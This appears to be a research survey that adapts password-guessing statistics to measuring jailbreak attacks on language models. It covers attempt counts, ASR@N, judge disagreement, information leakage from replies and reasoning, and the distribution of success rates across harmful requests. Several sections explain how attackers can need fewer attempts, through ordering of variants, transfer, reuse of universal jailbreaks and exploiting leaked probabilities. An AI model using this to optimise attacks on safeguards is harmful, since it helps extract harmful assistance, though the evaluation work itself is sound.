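As a rule of thumb, Bonneau estimates that passwords provide about 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries a few popular guesses on many accounts through the login page, where sites can limit attempts. They provide about 20 bits against an offline attacker who has stolen the hashed passwords, can test guesses freely, and wants to crack half the accounts.

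The figures for one and ten guesses are very reliable because they depend only on common passwords. Figures for larger shares are harder to estimate, since 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else in the sample had. For these figures, Bonneau fitted a statistical model of how common the rare passwords are. A test showed that the model doesn't match the data exactly, but its estimates stayed within 1 bit with a sample of 500,000 users instead of 69 million.

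Sample size also affects the Zipf exponents. A small sample contains few repeats, so it makes passwords look more varied than they are. Within the Yahoo data alone, Bonneau's fits are equivalent to s = 0.31 with 100,000 users and s = 0.50 with all 69 million. Malone and Maher's s rises from 0.23 for their smallest list to 0.79 for their largest, and some of that rise may come from sample size rather than from differences in how the sites' users behave.

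Comparisons between groups of users show why a single number is not enough to describe password strength. German-language users' passwords were stronger than English-language users' against ten guesses (9.7 bits compared with 9.0), but weaker against an attacker who wants half the accounts (19.7 bits of α-guesswork compared with 21.5). Users of Yahoo's shopping service, who had stored a payment card, scored 10.5 bits against ten guesses, compared with 9.1 for all users, but there was practically no difference against an attacker who wants half the accounts. The shopping users seem to have avoided the worst passwords without otherwise choosing better ones.

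A researcher who reports only one of these figures could conclude that a stored payment card makes people much more careful or that it has no effect, depending on which figure it is. Reporting the whole curve of accounts broken against guesses made is better. If there is only room for one number, it should come with the share of accounts or the number of guesses it refers to. For the same reason, it is better to report ASR@N at several values of N, or N_τ with its τ, than one average number of jailbreak attempts.

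Bonneau's approach assumes an ideal attacker who knows the best order in which to guess passwords, so it doesn't depend on anyone's cracking skill. However, it needs a frequency list from a very large number of users, and it can't measure the strength of a password that appears only once. Testers of language models have no such list for prompts, so their position is closer to that of password researchers who have to run attacks and count the guesses.

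### Counting guesses with cracking software

Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues (2012), in *Guess again (and again and again)*, paid online workers to create 12,000 passwords under seven sets of rules. They then calculated how many guesses a cracking program designed by Weir and others would need to find each one.

That program learns from known passwords. It treats "monkey99" as a structure, six letters followed by two digits, filled with the strings "monkey" and "99". It multiplies the frequencies of the structure and of each string to get the password's probability, and guesses the most probable passwords first. Because this order is fixed, Kelley and colleagues could calculate a password's guess number, its position in the order, without making the guesses. They built a table of all groups of equally likely guesses. For each password, they added up the sizes of the groups that come before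 its own, then added its position within its group.

Building the tables took days on 64 computers, and the researchers stopped at 50 trillion guesses. A password beyond that limit is a censored result, because they know only that its guess number is higher.

The table gives results for four of the policies when the program had also trained on some of the study's own passwords.

| Policy | Cracked after a billion guesses | Cracked by the end |
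| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 characters | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| 8 characters, not on a list of five billion likely guesses | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| 8 characters with upper and lower case, a digit and a symbol, and no dictionary word | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| 16 characters | 9.5% | 14.6% |

After a billion guesses, the 16-character policy looks much worse than the complicated 8-character one, but by the end of the guessing it is clearly the best. NIST's formula gives both policies 30 bits of entropy. Kelley and colleagues also estimated each policy's entropy from the passwords themselves. The resulting ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the share cracked after a trillion guesses, but not after a million or a billion.

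Adding a large cracking dictionary and passwords from the study itself to the program's training data nearly doubled the number of cracked passwords, on average, under the three hardest policies, but made little difference under the easier ones. So a poorly prepared attack makes all passwords look stronger than they are, but especially the strong ones, which exaggerates their advantage over the weak ones.

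The choice of test passwords can also bias the results. Kelley and colleagues compared passwords that people created under the complicated 8-character rules with passwords that happened to meet those rules when the rules didn't apply. The program cracked 40.9% of the passwords created under the rules but only 25.8% of the others, probably because people who add symbols without being told to are more careful in general. Weir and colleagues had imitated length requirements by selecting passwords that happened to be long enough, so their results may make longer minimum lengths look more effective than they would be in practice.

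### Automated tools and professional crackers

Results can depend greatly on the attacker. Bonneau reports that Dell'Amico, Michiardi and Roudier, in *Password strength*, cracked the same MySpace passwords as an earlier analyst about a hundred times more efficiently, simply by using a better word list. Weir and colleagues' experiments show a similar contrast. A standard cracking program with a general dictionary, which was not meant for short attacks, cracked about 1% of passwords in 50,000 guesses, while their list of popular passwords cracked over 25% of passwords with at least seven characters.

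*Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic comparison between researchers' tools and professionals. It tested four automated approaches on 13,345 passwords from earlier studies. Two were popular cracking programs, John the Ripper and Hashcat, which take a list of words and apply rules such as adding a digit or replacing "a" with "@". The other two were statistical models. One improved on the program Kelley and colleagues had used, and the other was a Markov model, which predicts each character from the ones before it. The researchers also hired KoreLogic, a security company that organizes a password-cracking contest.

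For passwords with at least eight characters and all four character types, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Share cracked |
| --- | --- |
| Hashcat, default rules | About 2% |
| John the Ripper, default rules | Under 3% |
| John the Ripper, expert rules | 29% |
| Hashcat, expert rules | 30% |
| At least one of the four automated approaches, within 10^13 guesses | Over 40% |
| Professionals, within 10^14 guesses | 44% |

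The default rules ran out of guesses early, so part of the difference is due to the length of the attack. But many published studies had used default settings, and their readers would have concluded that nearly all such passwords were safe.

On long passwords, the automated tools were ahead of the professionals for at least the first million guesses. The professionals improved sharply after about 10^13 guesses, when an analyst looked at the passwords they had already cracked and wrote new rules. None of the automated tools could adapt in this way. In a separate trial on similar passwords, KoreLogic's own rules helped much more than its word list, and rules written during the attack added another large gain.

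Even tools that crack similar shares of a list often crack different passwords. Ur and colleagues compared guess numbers from John the Ripper and the structure-based statistical model. For 51% of the passwords that at least one of them guessed, the two numbers differed by more than a factor of ten, and for some by a factor of over a trillion. John the Ripper found "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st guess, while the structure model never found it. The model splits a password wherever the type of character changes, so it treats this one as unrelated fragments instead of a word.

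Ur and colleagues recommend running several well-configured tools and recording the lowest guess number for each password. Up to about 10^13 guesses, this minimum was a good and usually conservative estimate of how many guesses professionals needed. It slightly overstates an attacker's ability, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which tool will work best. But an attacker who alternates between four tools needs at most four times the minimum, a difference of only 2 bits.

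Relying on a single tool is less of a problem when comparing large groups of passwords. All four approaches led to similar conclusions about which policies were stronger. Relying on one tool is riskiest for claims about an individual password or a particular feature, such as replacing letters with symbols.

The best possible attack breaks at least as many accounts as any tool researchers try with the same number of guesses, so a tool's result is an upper limit on the passwords' strength. Likewise, ASR@N for a single jailbreak method is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve with N attempts. The password results suggest that the gap between the measured result and the best possible one can be very large when testers use an attack with its default settings.

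Adding more tools narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because new tools keep appearing. A year after the comparison with professionals, *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) proposed neural networks as another way to model how people choose passwords.

### Estimating guess numbers by sampling

Running or simulating trillions of guesses takes a lot of computation, and the guessing still stops before it reaches the strongest passwords, which gives only a lower bound on their strength. *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Dell'Amico and Filippone, 2015) introduced a way to estimate a password's guess number, the number of guesses an attacker needs to reach it, from a small random sample.

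The method works with any model that assigns probabilities to passwords and can generate random passwords with those probabilities. An attacker who uses the model guesses the most likely passwords first, so a password's guess number is essentially the number of passwords with a higher probability under the model. The method estimates this number by generating n random passwords from the model and adding up 1/(n·p) for those more likely than the target, where p is each one's probability.

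Each sampled password stands for many others that the sample missed. In a sample of 1,000, a password with probability one in a million counts as 1,000 passwords. Less likely passwords count for more, which exactly offsets how rarely they are drawn. In a single draw, a password appears with probability p and then contributes 1/p, so on average it contributes 1, whatever its probability. The total therefore averages to the number of passwords more likely than the target, which is what the method is meant to find.

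The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Dell'Amico and Filippone found that 100 to 1,000 samples are enough to get the order of magnitude right, and that 100,000 samples reduce the error to about 1%. The same sample works for every target, so after sorting it once, a program can look up each new password in a fraction of a second. The method can evaluate passwords that take around 2^80 guesses, or about 10^24, while Kelley and colleagues' tables stopped at about 2^45. Stanek made the estimates slightly more precise and the lookups faster in *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (2024).

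With this longer range, Dell'Amico and Filippone compared several guessing models and found that the best choice depended on how many guesses the attacker could make. Larger training sets helped against passwords of average strength but made little difference for very easy or very hard ones.

The 1% is the error in predicting how many guesses one particular model would need to find a password. A better attacker might need far fewer, and no amount of sampling from the model can show this.

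### Bounds on the best possible attack

Newer work tries to measure how far cracking tools are from the best attack. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) calculates upper and lower bounds on the β-success-rate of an attacker who knows the exact password distribution, for eight datasets including RockYou and Yahoo. Each bound comes with a limit on the probability that it is wrong.

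In a simple version of the idea, researchers split a list of passwords in two, rank the passwords in one half by popularity, and use the top β as guesses against the other half. An attacker who knows the true distribution would do at least as well on average, so the share guessed is a lower bound on that attacker's success rate, apart from sampling error. Using the same guesses against the half they came from tends to overstate the success rate, because the ranking also reflects chance repeats in that half, so this second figure serves as an upper bound.

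The two figures nearly agree for common passwords but diverge as the guesses reach passwords that occur only once or twice in the sample. If the attacker guesses every password in the first half, the upper figure is always 100%, however strong the passwords are.

The 2021 study plots its bounds next to the guessing curves of leading cracking models, each tested on 25,000 passwords per dataset. Where a model's curve falls clearly below the lower bound, a better attack must exist, even if nobody has built it.

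## What counts as a guess against a language model

Unlike someone guessing a password, an attacker trying to jailbreak a model is not looking for one fixed string, so anyone applying the mathematics of guessing must first decide what counts as the secret. The theorems below come from research on passwords and codes. Applying them to jailbreaks is new reasoning that experiments have only partly tested.

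### The working variant as the secret

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation that turns a plain harmful request into a new prompt. Sending the request unchanged also counts as an attack. We call each transformation a variant and assume for now that exactly one variant on the attacker's list works on a given request. The secret is which variant works, and each attempt with a variant is a guess.

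p_i is the probability the attacker assigns to variant i being the one that works. The attacker might base these probabilities on earlier tests on other requests or other models. Two attackers with different experience therefore face different guessing problems against the same model.

Suppose an attacker has 65 variants. One is a favorite with probability 0.36, and the other 64 have probability 0.01 each. The best single attempt succeeds 36% of the time, which corresponds to a min-entropy of log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. An attacker who works through the list from most to least likely needs the ordered guesswork, which is

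1 × 0.36 + (2 + 3 + … + 65) × 0.01 = 21.8 attempts on average

### Guessing without memory

A program that rewords a request at random doesn't usually check whether it has tried a wording before. *Why Botnets Work* (Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues, 2018) studies the same situation for passwords. Websites block an internet address after too many wrong guesses, so attackers spread their guesses over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. These computers can't easily coordinate, and if they all work through the same list, they repeat each other's guesses. The solution is for each computer to draw guesses at random from the same probability distribution.

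Let q_i be the probability that the attacker draws variant i. If variant i is the one that works, each attempt succeeds with probability q_i, and the average number of attempts is 1/q_i. Weighting each case by its probability gives

average attempts = Σ p_i/q_i

An attacker who draws each variant with the probability that it is right, so that q_i = p_i, needs 65 attempts on average, because each of the 65 variants contributes a term of 1 to the sum. An attacker who ignores the probabilities and draws all variants equally often also needs 65.

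There is a better choice between these two. Raising q_i slightly lowers the average by p_i/q_i² for each unit of added probability. While this figure differs between variants, the attacker can gain by moving probability from variants with a low figure to variants with a high one. At the best mix it is the same for all of them, so q_i is proportional to √p_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that no other choice does better:

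(Σ √p_i)² = (Σ √(p_i/q_i) · √q_i)² ≤ (Σ p_i/q_i) · (Σ q_i) = Σ p_i/q_i

The last step holds because the q_i add up to 1. The two sides are equal when q_i is proportional to √p_i. The average is then (Σ √p_i)², which is 2 to the power of the order-1/2 Rényi entropy. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020) credit this result to Sundaresan in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* For the 65 variants, the square roots add up to 0.6 + 64 × 0.1 = 7, so the average is 49 attempts.

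The limits on ordered guesswork also show how much a guesser gains by remembering past attempts. If E[G] is the average number of attempts for ordered guessing and M is the number of variants, a guesser without memory needs between 2·E[G] − 1 and (1 + ln M)·E[G] attempts on average. Forgetting past attempts therefore roughly doubles the work at best, and multiplies it by less than 15 even with a million variants.

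The table compares the strategies for the 65 variants.

| Strategy | Success on first attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Average attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work through the list in order | 36% | 45% | 100% | 21.8 |
| Draw in proportion to p | 14% | 42% | 77% | 65 |
| Draw in proportion to √p | 4% | 30% | 85% | 49 |

The square-root strategy needs fewer attempts on average than the other random strategy, but it is worse for an attacker who can make only ten attempts, because it uses more of them on unlikely variants. Unlike a guesser with an ordered list, a guesser without memory has no single strategy that is best for every number of attempts.

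Salamatian and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,000 common passwords from a leak at Adobe. Drawing passwords in proportion to their popularity took 10,000 guesses on average, while drawing them in proportion to the square root of their popularity took about 6,600. The first method was better for an attacker who made only a few guesses.

An attacker's beliefs may also be wrong, and Kumar and colleagues give an exact formula for the resulting penalty. If the attacker in the example favors the wrong variant, and another variant has the probability of 0.36, the square-root strategy takes 69 attempts on average instead of 49. Working through the list in the mistaken order takes about 33 instead of 22.

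Merhav and Cohen (2018), in *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute–Force Attacks*, consider a guesser who doesn't remember past guesses or know the probabilities. The guesser can favor strings that compress well by halving the chance of drawing a string for each extra bit of its compressed length. For long strings from a wide class of random sources, the average number of guesses then grows with string length at the same rate as for a guesser who knows the probabilities. Nobody has shown that successful jailbreaks follow such statistics, so this result doesn't yet give an attempt count for a language model.

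### When the replies are random too

In all these calculations, the variant that works stays the same throughout the attack. But when a language model samples its replies, a variant that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends it again.

The opposite extreme is a secret that changes after every attempt, with a new working variant drawn from the same probabilities. The attacker learns nothing from a failure that helps with the next attempt, so the best strategy is to keep guessing the most likely variant. Each attempt succeeds with probability p_1, so the average number of attempts is 1/p_1, or 2 to the power of the min-entropy. In the example, this is 2.8 attempts, compared with 21.8 for the fixed secret. The 1/p formula assumes this case, where p is constant.

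Real models fall between these extremes: some variants work better than others, but few work every time. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, therefore counts variants and replies separately. If the attacker tries N random variants and gets M replies to each, the chance of at least one success on a request is

1 − (average over variants of (1 − s)^M)^N

where s is the chance that one reply to a given variant succeeds.

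Two models can each give harmful help on 1% of single attempts but respond differently to repeated prompts. On model A, one prompt variant in 100 always works and the rest never do. On model B, every variant works 1% of the time. An attacker who tries 100 random variants once each has a 63% chance of success against either model. An attacker who sends one random variant 100 times has a 63% chance against B but only a 1% chance against A. So a report of "100 attempts" is incomplete unless it includes the number of variants the testers used.

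In Biroli's main experiment, each variant added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. He collected 300 replies to each of 100 variants per request. A simple statistical model based on the language model's internal state just before it replied explained 69% of the variation in success rates between variants. So the variant itself matters a good deal, as the guessing analogy requires. An extra reply helped about as much as an extra variant until each variant had very roughly 2 to 15 replies, depending on the model, according to his fitted values. After that, extra replies helped less.

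How testers divide up their attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks.

The model's settings also affect s. Monteuuis and colleagues note that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature, although a higher temperature can raise the success rate without any improvement in the attack. Biroli gives a formula that predicts the success rate at one temperature from data at another. If a variant succeeds 1% of the time at temperature 1.0, the formula, using a value typical of one of his models, predicts about 0.07% at temperature 0.5, which raises the average number of attempts from 100 to about 1,350.

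A single-attempt test can miss the effect of temperature. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, the average success rate of one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied. If some requests go from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding, a persistent attacker benefits even when the average stays the same.

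### Where the analogy breaks down

An account has one correct password, but thousands of prompt variants may get a model to comply with the same harmful request. If K of M variants work and the attacker tries them in random order without repeats, the average number of attempts until one works is (M + 1)/(K + 1). If the attacker instead picks at random from all M variants each time, so repeats are possible, the average is M/K.

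| Working variants out of 1,000 | Average without repeats | Average with repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 91 | 100 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10 |

Remembering which variants have already been tried halves the expected number of attempts when only one variant works, but makes almost no difference when a hundred do. Zhang and colleagues use the formula for guessing without repeats to estimate attempts to first success from a stored set of results. They report the median over requests with at least one success, which excludes requests for which every attempt failed.

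When several variants can work, their probabilities no longer need to add up to 1, and the square-root formula doesn't apply. Trying the most likely variants first may not be best either. Suppose variants A and B work in the same 50% of cases, and variant C works in 40%, all among the cases where A and B fail. If A fails, B will fail too, so the attacker should try C next, even though B was more likely to work at the start. To choose the best order, an attacker needs to know which variants fail together as well as how often each succeeds.

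A password guesser with a complete list always succeeds eventually, but a model might refuse every variant the attacker can produce. If that happens for 10% of requests, the average number of attempts is infinite, and no number of attempts is enough to reach a 95% success rate. In Biroli's tests, which went up to 10,000 variants per request, as many as 43 of 400 requests had no successful variant under the stricter ways of judging. Such a test can't show whether success on those requests is impossible or just very rare.

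Jailbreaks can also partly succeed, because an incomplete answer may still help an attacker, whereas a password with one wrong character usually opens nothing. Merhav and Cohen explain that information theorists call guessing "lossy" when any guess close enough to the secret counts as correct. For language models, the judge decides what is close enough. Biroli had two judge programs label the same replies. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%, a fifteenfold difference in the apparent success rate. In a blind check, human readers agreed with only 14% of the first program's flags and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in 3% of the replies they checked that both programs had passed.

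The choice of judge can change the result even more for a single type of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested requests translated into less widely used languages. The average success rate was 96% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers.

An attacker who asks a model for technical help may not know which of a hundred answers is correct, whereas a login page shows whether a guessed password is right. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of scoring repeated attempts. The judge can check all the responses for a success, or a separate program can play the attacker and choose one response for the judge to assess. The usual ASR@N uses the first method, which counts a success even if the attacker could not have recognized the right answer, so it overestimates the success rate of attackers who lack that expertise.

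Attackers can also reuse a successful guess against a language model. Guessing one randomly generated password doesn't help with the next account, but a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. If finding one takes 1,000 attempts and it then works on each of 100 requests, the total is about 11 attempts per request. A test that restarts the search for every request would give a much higher number.

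Attackers can also develop prompt variants on one model and then use them on another, which researchers call a transfer attack. The target's provider sees only the last few attempts, just as a website doesn't see the guesses that an attacker tests offline against stolen password data.

Finally, the provider can change which variants work. If it blocks the favorite variant in the example of 65, and nothing else changes, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding with that list falls from 100% to 64%. Random changes could do more harm than good, since the attacker needed only 2.8 attempts on average when the working variant changed every time. A provider benefits from blocking the variants that attackers are most likely to use, and once it does, any earlier attempt count is out of date.

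### Attackers who learn from replies

A guesser normally learns only whether the latest guess was right, but an attacker can often learn more from a language model's response. A refusal may include the reasons for it, and some services also show the model's reasoning or the probabilities of the words in its output. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe a filter that returns the same fixed refusal to every blocked attempt, so an attacker learns almost nothing from each refusal.

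In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) try to put an upper bound on how quickly any attacker can learn a hidden property, T. Z is everything the service reveals in one reply, and the mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T.

Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely variants works. Testing a single variant gives about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no, while learning which half of the list contains the right one gives one bit. An attacker who can only test variants one at a time needs about 512 attempts on average, but one who can learn which half of the remaining list contains the right variant needs only 10. Guesswork and Shannon entropy differ in the same way, because guesswork is based on single guesses and entropy on more powerful questions.

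Kaneko and Baldwin's main claim is that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε)/I(Z;T)

queries. For ε = 5%, the top of the fraction is 4.3 bits. A leak of 0.0043 bits per query would then mean at least 1,000 queries, and ten times the leak would mean at least 100.

The researchers tested the claim on seven models, none of them recent: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The three tasks were to extract a service's hidden instructions, get harmful answers, and recover text that the researchers had tried to make the model forget. Each attacker saw the model's answer alone or with word probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both.

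One automated attack paraphrased the request without using the model's earlier replies, and two others adapted their prompts to those replies. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries. For the harmful requests, an attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the answer.

Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Seeing word probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Lower temperatures reduced the estimated leak and raised the number of queries needed.

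Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the paraphrasing attack. Slopes near zero are expected for the paraphrasing attack, because it doesn't use the leaked information.

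The adaptive results are good evidence that revealing more to an attacker can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because it isn't clear what the estimated leak measures. In the jailbreak task, the moderation tool's verdict depends only on the answer, which the attacker sees in all four settings, so adding word probabilities or reasoning can't provide more information about that verdict. Yet the reported leak rises by about half a bit per query when they are added. Either the extra material made the verdict easier for the estimation program to predict, or the leak concerns something broader, such as which prompts will work later.

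The estimates are also meant to be lower limits on the true leak. This is cautious for testing the theory, but a provider who uses too low a figure would overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, acknowledges that the estimates are approximate and adds that response times and caching can leak information that isn't in the reply's text.

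### Does learning change 1/ε into log(1/ε)?

Kaneko and Baldwin write that an attacker needs about 1/ε queries when a service leaks almost no information, but only about log(1/ε) when it leaks even a small fixed amount. For ε = 0.1%, the first would be 1,000 queries and the second a constant times 10. In their abstract, they call the growth in the almost-no-leak case quadratic, which doesn't match 1/ε, and the paper proves neither the quadratic rate nor the 1/ε rate.

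The constant-p case already contradicts the claim as a general rule. Setting the chance of N failures, (1 − p)^N, equal to ε gives

N = ln(1/ε)/(−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/ε)/p

Even though this attacker learns nothing from the replies, the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, cutting the failure probability ε from 1% to 0.1% takes 229 more attempts.

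Differences in difficulty between requests can produce the 1/ε pattern even if what the attacker learns doesn't change. Suppose p is constant for each request but spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^N, which is 1/(N + 1), so reducing that share to ε takes 1/ε − 1 attempts. The attacker succeeds quickly on the easy requests and spends most of the attempts on the few with a very small p. If very small values of p are more common, the number of attempts can grow quadratically in 1/ε. Biroli's measurements suggest that no single power of 1/ε fits real models over the whole range.

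The table shows how the number of attempts depends on the assumptions. All the figures are calculated.

| Situation | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| One of 1,000 equally likely variants works, no repeats | 900 | 990 | 999 |
| p spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Answering a yes-or-no question from hints that are right 60% of the time (average) | 25 | 59 | 90 |

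Kaneko and Baldwin's logarithm properly applies to the kind of problem in the last row. The attacker collects noisy hints until one answer is far enough ahead, and reducing the error by a given factor takes a roughly fixed number of extra hints. Their formula is right to be logarithmic here, but its minimum is too high. It gives a minimum of 343 queries for an error of 0.1%, while this simple method averages 90.

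The formula fails completely for hints without noise. If a reply always gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, it carries 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula requires 10 queries for a 0.1% chance of error. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which links the chance of error to the remaining uncertainty, but its final step doesn't follow from that inequality. A yes-or-no target contains at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so no attacker can need 10 bits of information about it. *Spore* (2026), which applies the same formula to extracting private data, notes that one query can reveal at most 1 bit about such a target, a limit that also applies to all the queries combined.

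Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for a target with K equally likely values, and this one is sound under its assumptions:

N ≥ ((1 − ε)·log₂ K − 1)/I(Z;T)

This bound suits jailbreaks better because an attacker wants to know which variant works, and being certain that a model refuses doesn't get them an answer. With 1,024 variants, 1 bit per query and ε = 1%, the minimum is 9 queries, close to the 10 needed to find the variant by repeatedly halving the list. The minimum depends mainly on the number of variants and hardly changes with ε.

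The contrast between 1/ε and log(1/ε) makes sense if ε is the share of variants that work. If one variant in 1,024 works, blind random guessing takes 1/ε = 1,024 attempts on average, while halving the list with each attempt takes log₂(1/ε) = 10. Halving takes fewer attempts because the replies give the attacker information about variants they haven't tried.

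## Why an average over requests can mislead

The formulas for repeated attempts use a single success probability, p, but a test covers many requests, and p can differ between them by a factor of a thousand or more. A tester who wants one number can average either the success rates or the attempt counts, and the two methods lead to very different answers.

Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. The easy ones take 10 attempts on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so the overall average is 505 attempts. The average p is 0.0505, which corresponds to a single-sample refusal rate of about 95%. Applying the 1/p shortcut to that average gives only about 20 attempts, which is too low by a factor of about 25.

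The shortcut never overestimates the average number of attempts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of p times the average of 1/p is at least the square of the average of √p·√(1/p), which is 1. The average of 1/p is therefore at least 1 divided by the average p, and the two are equal only if every request has the same p.

The smaller number is correct for an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt and accepts any harmful answer. Feng and colleagues treat this case separately, as a model of a provider that sees a stream of unrelated attacks. In the example, this attacker needs 20 attempts on average, while an attacker who picks one request at random and keeps trying it needs 505.

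### Easy requests fall first

Variation in p also makes later attempts look less effective, as in the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. In the two-group example, this happens even though no request becomes harder to break. The first attempt succeeds on about 5% of requests. After ten attempts, about two thirds of the easy requests have been broken but nearly all the hard ones remain, so the next attempt succeeds on only 2.7% of those remaining. After 50 attempts, the success rate drops to 0.15%.

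A recent test of Claude models found successes bunched at the start in this way. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests. In one of them, a second language model rewrote each request in a branching search up to three steps deep, and five judge models from different developers checked the apparent successes. On Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step. On its successor, Fable 5.1, it was 364 of 670. (Elsewhere the study gives totals of 393 and 685, so the shares are approximate.)

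If every request had the same chance of succeeding at every step, the first-step result on Fable 5 would imply about 470 more successes over the next two steps, but there were 230. The same calculation for Fable 5.1 gives about 680, but there were 306.

A mix of easy and hard requests could by itself explain the drop. The Fable 5 figures fit a list where 7.6% of requests succeed 41% of the time at each step and the rest never succeed. But this fit uses two unknowns to match only two numbers, so it is not evidence that the list looks like this. The attack itself could also have caused some of the drop.

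One possibility is that the rewriting model ran short of ideas and produced three versions of the same approach.

Early stopping is another possible cause. A fast scoring program ended the search on a request as soon as it flagged a success. On Fable 5, the judges later rejected about 40% of those flags, so false positives ended some searches before they had used all their steps. This can't be the main cause, because the judges rejected only 6% of the flags on Fable 5.1, where successes came just as early.

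Other features of the attack should have made the later steps more successful. The rewriting model could learn from earlier refusals, and later steps probably sent more prompts than the first because promising branches split. The results are therefore hard to explain without some variation between requests, although three steps are too few to show how hard the remaining requests are.

Franco's conclusion that extra steps bring an attacker diminishing returns is true for the list as a whole. But an attacker who has failed three times on one request shouldn't necessarily give up, because p for that request may be the same as it was at the start.

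Older experiments give cleaner evidence, because their attack didn't learn from replies. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made random changes to 159 harmful requests and tried each up to 10,000 times on the leading models of that year. On the Claude and GPT models, 53 to 71% of successes came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22 to 30% on the Gemini models.

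For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR@100 was 41% and ASR@10,000 was 78%. If all requests had the same p, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would mean 99.5% after 1,000. The random changes couldn't become less effective over time, so the slow rise must come mostly from differences between requests.

### Failures under a Beta distribution

To predict the curve, a tester needs to know how p varies over the list. Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density at p is proportional to

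p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1)

A small α means many requests with p close to 0, and a small β means many with p close to 1. The average p is α/(α + β). With α = β = 1, every value of p is equally likely, as in the earlier example where a share 1/(N + 1) of requests survived N attempts.

A request with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor raises the second exponent by N and leaves the first alone. The requests that survive therefore also follow a Beta distribution, with β + N in place of β, and their average p is

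α/(α + β + N)

That is the chance that the next attempt succeeds on a surviving request. The share of requests that survive all N attempts is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Once N is large, each further attempt removes a share of about α/N of the survivors. A quantity that shrinks by α/N at each step falls in proportion to N^−α, which gives

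ASR@N ≈ 1 − C·N^−α, where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The result is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by 10^α. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails instead falls exponentially.

Only the Beta distribution's shape near zero matters here. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average failure rate over a list of requests falls as a power law in the number of attempts if and only if the density of p follows a power law near zero. A few extremely hard requests are enough to slow the fall of the whole average.

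Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in one of their simulations. The table gives results calculated from these values for an attacker who gives up on a request after a set number of attempts.

| Most attempts per request | Share broken (ASR@N) | Average attempts made per request | Attempts made per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 41% | 7.6 | 19 |
| 100 | 74% | 40 | 54 |
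| 1,000 | 89% | 172 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 702 | 733 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | 11,200 | 11,300 |

Half the requests can be broken within 18 attempts each, but it takes up to about 6,600 attempts per request to break 95% of them and about 370,000 to break 99%. An attacker who moves on to another request after every failure averages 11 attempts per success. One who tries each request up to 10,000 times averages 733, because most of the attempts go to the few requests the model keeps refusing.

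### The infinite average

The third column of the table keeps growing about fourfold for every tenfold rise in the limit. With no limit, the average number of attempts to first success is infinite, although each request has a finite average of 1/p.

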